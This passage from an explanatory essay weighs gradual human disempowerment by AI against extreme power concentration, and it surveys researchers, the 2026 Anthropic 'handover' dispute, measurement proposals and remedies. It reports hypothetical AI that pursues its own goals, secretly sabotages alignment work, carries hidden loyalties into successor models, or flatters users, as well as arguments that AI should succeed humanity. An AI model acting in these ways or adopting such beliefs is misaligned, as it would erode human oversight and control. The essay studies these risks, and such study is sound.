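Davidson also tried to make the best case he could for the opposing view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. The AI systems don't plot to take over, but they spend some resources on goals that no human cares about. Firms use them anyway because the systems give them a competitive advantage.

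People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They decide that AI systems are entitled to their own projects, that AI should succeed humanity, or that nothing twenty years away matters. AI that contradicts these beliefs sells badly. A cautious minority keeps its savings in the stock market but has to use the same misaligned AI to keep up. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners would need to agree to stop, and no country lets a rival's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a promise to stop. Eventually more than 99% of what the AI systems produce serves their own ends.

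Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. He noted that radical cultural change often depends on an older generation dying, which might not happen here. A co-author answered that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die. Davidson also expected fewer people to hold power than the story required, which would make it easier for them to agree.

His more important doubt was whether AI would stay slightly misaligned for years when companies could assign millions of AIs to work on the problem. If those AIs were well enough aligned with the companies' aims, they would probably make progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allowed for a third case, in which the AIs neither helped much nor resisted correction.

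Davidson then repeated the exercise, assuming that developers could make AI as truthful and loyal to its users as they liked. They might not sell such AI, because it would embarrass them and customers would prefer flattery. Executives might come to believe what their own products told them, and then nobody would have a reliable warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and companies could keep a truthful version for themselves.

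In a thought experiment from the LessWrong discussion, two teams of humans and AI compete, and the one with more power after a week survives. The first team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must remain in charge. A defender of the thesis predicted that the first team would win but its humans would lose control. A sceptic replied that an aligned AI on the second team could compete in exactly the same way and still let its humans ultimately decide how to use the resources, with almost no disadvantage. If the second team first had to spend a month making its AI trustworthy, it would face that delay only once.

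Losing 5% of effective control once leaves 95% after twenty years, while losing 5% every year leaves about 36%, as in case B. Humanity-wide displacement is therefore much easier to believe if each new generation of AI requires people to give up either more control or more competitiveness. Another co-author told Davidson that this was his real objection. He expected safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would stop people from using a solution they already had.

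Misalignment therefore matters to the argument. Davidson's challenge is hardest to answer when every owner can have a loyal AI that competes as well as any other. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales likewise concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he calls the case for expecting this speculative.

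### Whether handing over control would be bad

Some people would welcome at least part of this process. Davidson points out that humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it might be "a grave mistake" to refuse to give control to AI that was better in all these respects and aligned with human interests. A capable agent may also give a person more effective control than they would have without it.

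Duvenaud partly shares this view. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AI, provided people would approve of the results if the AI asked them. He objects to letting competition determine those results, because he expects it to favour growth for its own sake.

In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that the gradual, peaceful disempowerment of humans could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people regret. But most people descend from commoners, who gained from that decline. Humans who lost power to AI would be in the aristocrats' position, so Barnett's argument depends on how much the interests of AI systems count.

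The question became a public argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives were at stake but would in many cases want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

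Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated position. Williams (2026) rejected Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements reasonably suggest support for a handover.

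Amodei's distinction matters, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI could come to govern by taking on more and more such tasks, without anyone deciding that it should. Amodei allowed that some automation may need to slow or stop, for example when it threatens severe job disruption or when AI helps build its successors without adequate supervision.

The dispute also bears on Davidson's hope that leaders would act together to keep their power. Public opposition from the heads of rival companies is mildly encouraging, although they have a commercial reason to look responsible and are still building AI to automate more work. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a less reassuring account of the wider industry in a Harvard lecture in October. He described a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive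 Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his audience to reject it.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who held this belief. He did not want AI to rule humanity permanently, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. One anonymous remark and a rival executive's impression are weak evidence of what the industry believes. If the belief is common, though, leaders may fail to coordinate even when none of them wants to give up power.

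## Which outcome is likelier, and what each would call for

Nobody has measured how likely elite capture or humanity-wide displacement is. A few researchers have offered guesses, but they were guessing about different things.

### What the guesses cover

Davidson comes closest to comparing the two outcomes. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that all humans could lose power even if engineers solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gives no probabilities, only this ratio, and it is unclear whether he means ten times less likely than each of the other two or than both together. He called the post "very rough" and wrote it after a couple of days with the gradual disempowerment paper.

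The guess also leaves out displacement by AI that is mildly misaligned but doesn't seek power, which Davidson considers the most distinctive version of the thesis. If competition strips most people of power while a few owners let it happen, he counts the result as power concentration. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment as a process could therefore accept his ratio.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI, after precautions, at roughly 10%. The 40% covers both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, so it doesn't show which of the two the commenter thought likelier.

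Hadshar leaves the ranking open. In *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, a forum post introducing her profile, she says she wishes researchers better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse. She told 80,000 Hours that she is very concerned about military power grabs but gives more weight than Davidson does to money and public understanding. She is most worried about scenarios that combine them.

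Two broader rankings don't settle which outcome is likelier either. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration as a core problem and gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority, but that is advice about what to work on. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who named job disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture among their top concerns. They feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, which could happen whether or not the companies' owners later lost control too.

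### Gradual at first, then sudden

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to lose influence gradually, as he thinks they already do in a few small ways, perhaps until AI runs much of the military. He expects them to then lose power quickly, such as through a coup or a takeover by some "weird quasi-cartel government". The slow phase makes the fast one easier. Today, if someone goes on the radio and claims to be the new president, people can phone soldiers they know and ask who is really in charge. If a few administrators controlled a robot army, nobody else could easily check.

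The slow phase might not need to last long. Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that armies adopt new technology too slowly for this kind of coup. Hadshar replied that the slowness made her more worried, because an army with little experience of vetting AI might suddenly have to rush. She added that coups have sometimes succeeded with very few soldiers because everyone else believed the plotters had already won. A small automated force might succeed the same way if its commander also controlled the news.

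If Duvenaud is right, asking which outcome is likelier is partly the wrong question, because both can happen in the same future. In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, people gradually lose influence in 30 and a small group ends up with unchecked power in 30, with 20 futures counting toward both totals. The two theses are equally likely in this example, at 30% each, and there is a 40% chance that at least one comes true. Ranking them would leave out the fact that in most futures where a small group takes power, people were already losing influence. The winner of a coup could also later lose effective control to the AI systems that had carried it out.

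### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but not feedback that could slow it. He thinks people would fight back, as did, for example, the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock of job losses, while China's Communist Party could control both the technology and public discussion of it. Fear of very powerful AI might even cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

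This is a good argument against a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment, but it is less useful for predicting who would win a revolt. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. If a government crushed an anti-AI movement with automated police, the result would be power concentration. He also allows that disempowerment might proceed gradually for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. That resembles Duvenaud's sequence, except that the public starts the sudden phase.

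Resistance would also have to come in time. A 2026 LessWrong post describes three obstacles that compound. People are slow to recognise scattered job losses as a general problem, legislatures take years to respond, and companies meanwhile use their growing wealth to weaken whatever laws pass. If a law could provide 60% of the restraint needed, but lobbying and poor enforcement removed nine-tenths of its effect, it would provide only 6%, though voters would see that the government had acted.

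Earlier campaigns against powerful companies such as Standard Oil took place while companies still needed workers. With AI, the job losses that alert people to the problem would also reduce their leverage. The poster built a simulation of this, but the dates it produces are weak evidence because the poster chose its settings. The simulation also treats the leading AI companies as roughly one bloc, though rivalry between the United States and China might prevent them from acting as one.

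### What researchers can measure so far

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there are no widely accepted measures of this erosion. They propose tracking decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. They would look at how these coalitions are distributed, and at the size and membership of the minimal ones, which can't spare any member. A committee of five shows how such measures could distinguish the two outcomes.

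| Committee | Members needed to decide | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, majority rule | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Five humans, chair decides alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three humans and two AIs, majority rule | 3 | 10 | 1 |

When the chair takes over, power is concentrated because the number of members needed for a decision falls from three to one. When AI systems take two seats, that number stays the same, but the humans can decide without AI support only if all three agree. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be a dictator or a group of AI systems, so its membership matters as well as its size. In real institutions, it is harder to count who is needed for a decision, because an AI with no vote can still choose which options the committee sees.

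Researchers lack a good measure of concentration too. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes one because no existing index tracks how power shifts among those who shape AI.

The most detailed data so far are about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including Duvenaud, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard for such a short scale.

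The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem. Usually the AI agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as an elaborate story of persecution. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

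In separate data from users who left feedback, such problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations positively more often than usual. That is some evidence against Davidson's hope that people will turn away from AI that harms them, although a quick rating doesn't measure what a user thinks months later.

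None of this shows who is gaining power. Someone who lets Claude write their love letters hasn't given up a vote or a share in a company. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a link to the gradual disempowerment thesis. In their account, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams stop exercising their own judgement, important work could drift away from human values.

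### Remedies for one danger or both

Hadshar suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, could help against several routes to concentration. It might reveal an executive secretly assembling a huge AI workforce, or a ministry that had handed most of its decisions to AI without anyone planning it. According to Qureshi's introduction to their interview, Hadshar is also enthusiastic about AI tools that help people make sense of events, and about giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A court with AI as good as the president's could scrutinise an order before it was too late to reverse it.

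Other remedies, such as audits for secret loyalties, are aimed mainly at coups. A company head might tell an AI system to build a secret loyalty into its successor, which would then do the same for the next generation. An audit that found the loyalty could prevent a coup. But it would find nothing wrong in an economy where every AI openly did what its company asked and people lost influence anyway. Audits may also fail when one company is far ahead, because its own systems may be the only ones capable of checking its products.

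80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that military AI require several independent authorisations before taking extreme actions. This would replace some of the protection that soldiers' ability to refuse orders now provides. For gradual losses, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments consider minimum requirements for human participation in areas such as democratic governance and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would give people effective control only if they could understand and reject what AI recommended.

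### Where the remedies conflict

AI that faithfully obeys its owners makes humanity-wide displacement less likely, because the owners keep control. But it also gives them workers and soldiers who never refuse orders. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a LessWrong post by a researcher at the group EuroSafeAI, proposes AI that follows the law instead of simply obeying its operator, and suggests giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check one another. Law-following AI would be a real obstacle to an illegal coup, but a much smaller one to a government that could rewrite the law.

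Davidson thinks it would help if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. These AIs would still be obedient, but more people would benefit from their obedience, if governments allowed it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and proposes AI that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals and distribute that ability fairly. The proposal is aimed at both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, but the study doesn't examine how much power people have over one another, which matters a great deal for concentration.

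Conversely, spreading AI widely could weaken an elite but strengthen the competition that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help prevent concentration but require strong defences against misuse. These models also spread less power than they seem to, since running AI on a large scale still depends on a few chipmakers and cloud companies. If power did spread, more companies and states would have to agree to any slowdown, which could make competition harder to restrain.

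In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), Ammann, now at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, discussed "domination" and "chaos" as two catastrophes to avoid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, because much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the powerful to account.

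Duvenaud compares humans to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows piece by piece, some neighbor will always want a little more land. He therefore thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, though this also frightens him because a badly designed system could lock in a bad future. Some ways of spreading AI conflict less with such coordination than others. For example, Hadshar's idea of equipping several branches of government with AI would limit a president without adding another company to the race.

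### Whether to act now or wait

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop it, and whoever is behind it will resist. If the problem were gradual, people would have time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. If all humans were losing power, they would all have a strong reason to fix the problem.

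This assumes that people would still be able to notice and respond. Hadshar suspects that public understanding has an early point of no return, and that a society that loses that understanding will probably lose everything else too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and gradually remove it, until people can still vote but can't contest what the institutions do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control may be too subtle to detect before humans have given up their authority. These arguments explain how waiting could fail, but they don't show that the point of no return would come early.

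Duvenaud's sequence is a more direct challenge because it links the gradual loss of influence to coups, which Davidson already considers urgent. If that loss makes coups easier, part of the gradual problem is urgent too, and the time to study it may end abruptly.

Davidson's case for waiting is stronger against remedies with serious downsides. A broad ban on replacing people with AI, for example, might also block the handover to well-aligned AI that he would welcome. Keeping the ability to change course has far fewer downsides. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean retaining the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A tax office could try working without AI for a week. If it couldn't cope, it would find out while it could still hire experienced people.
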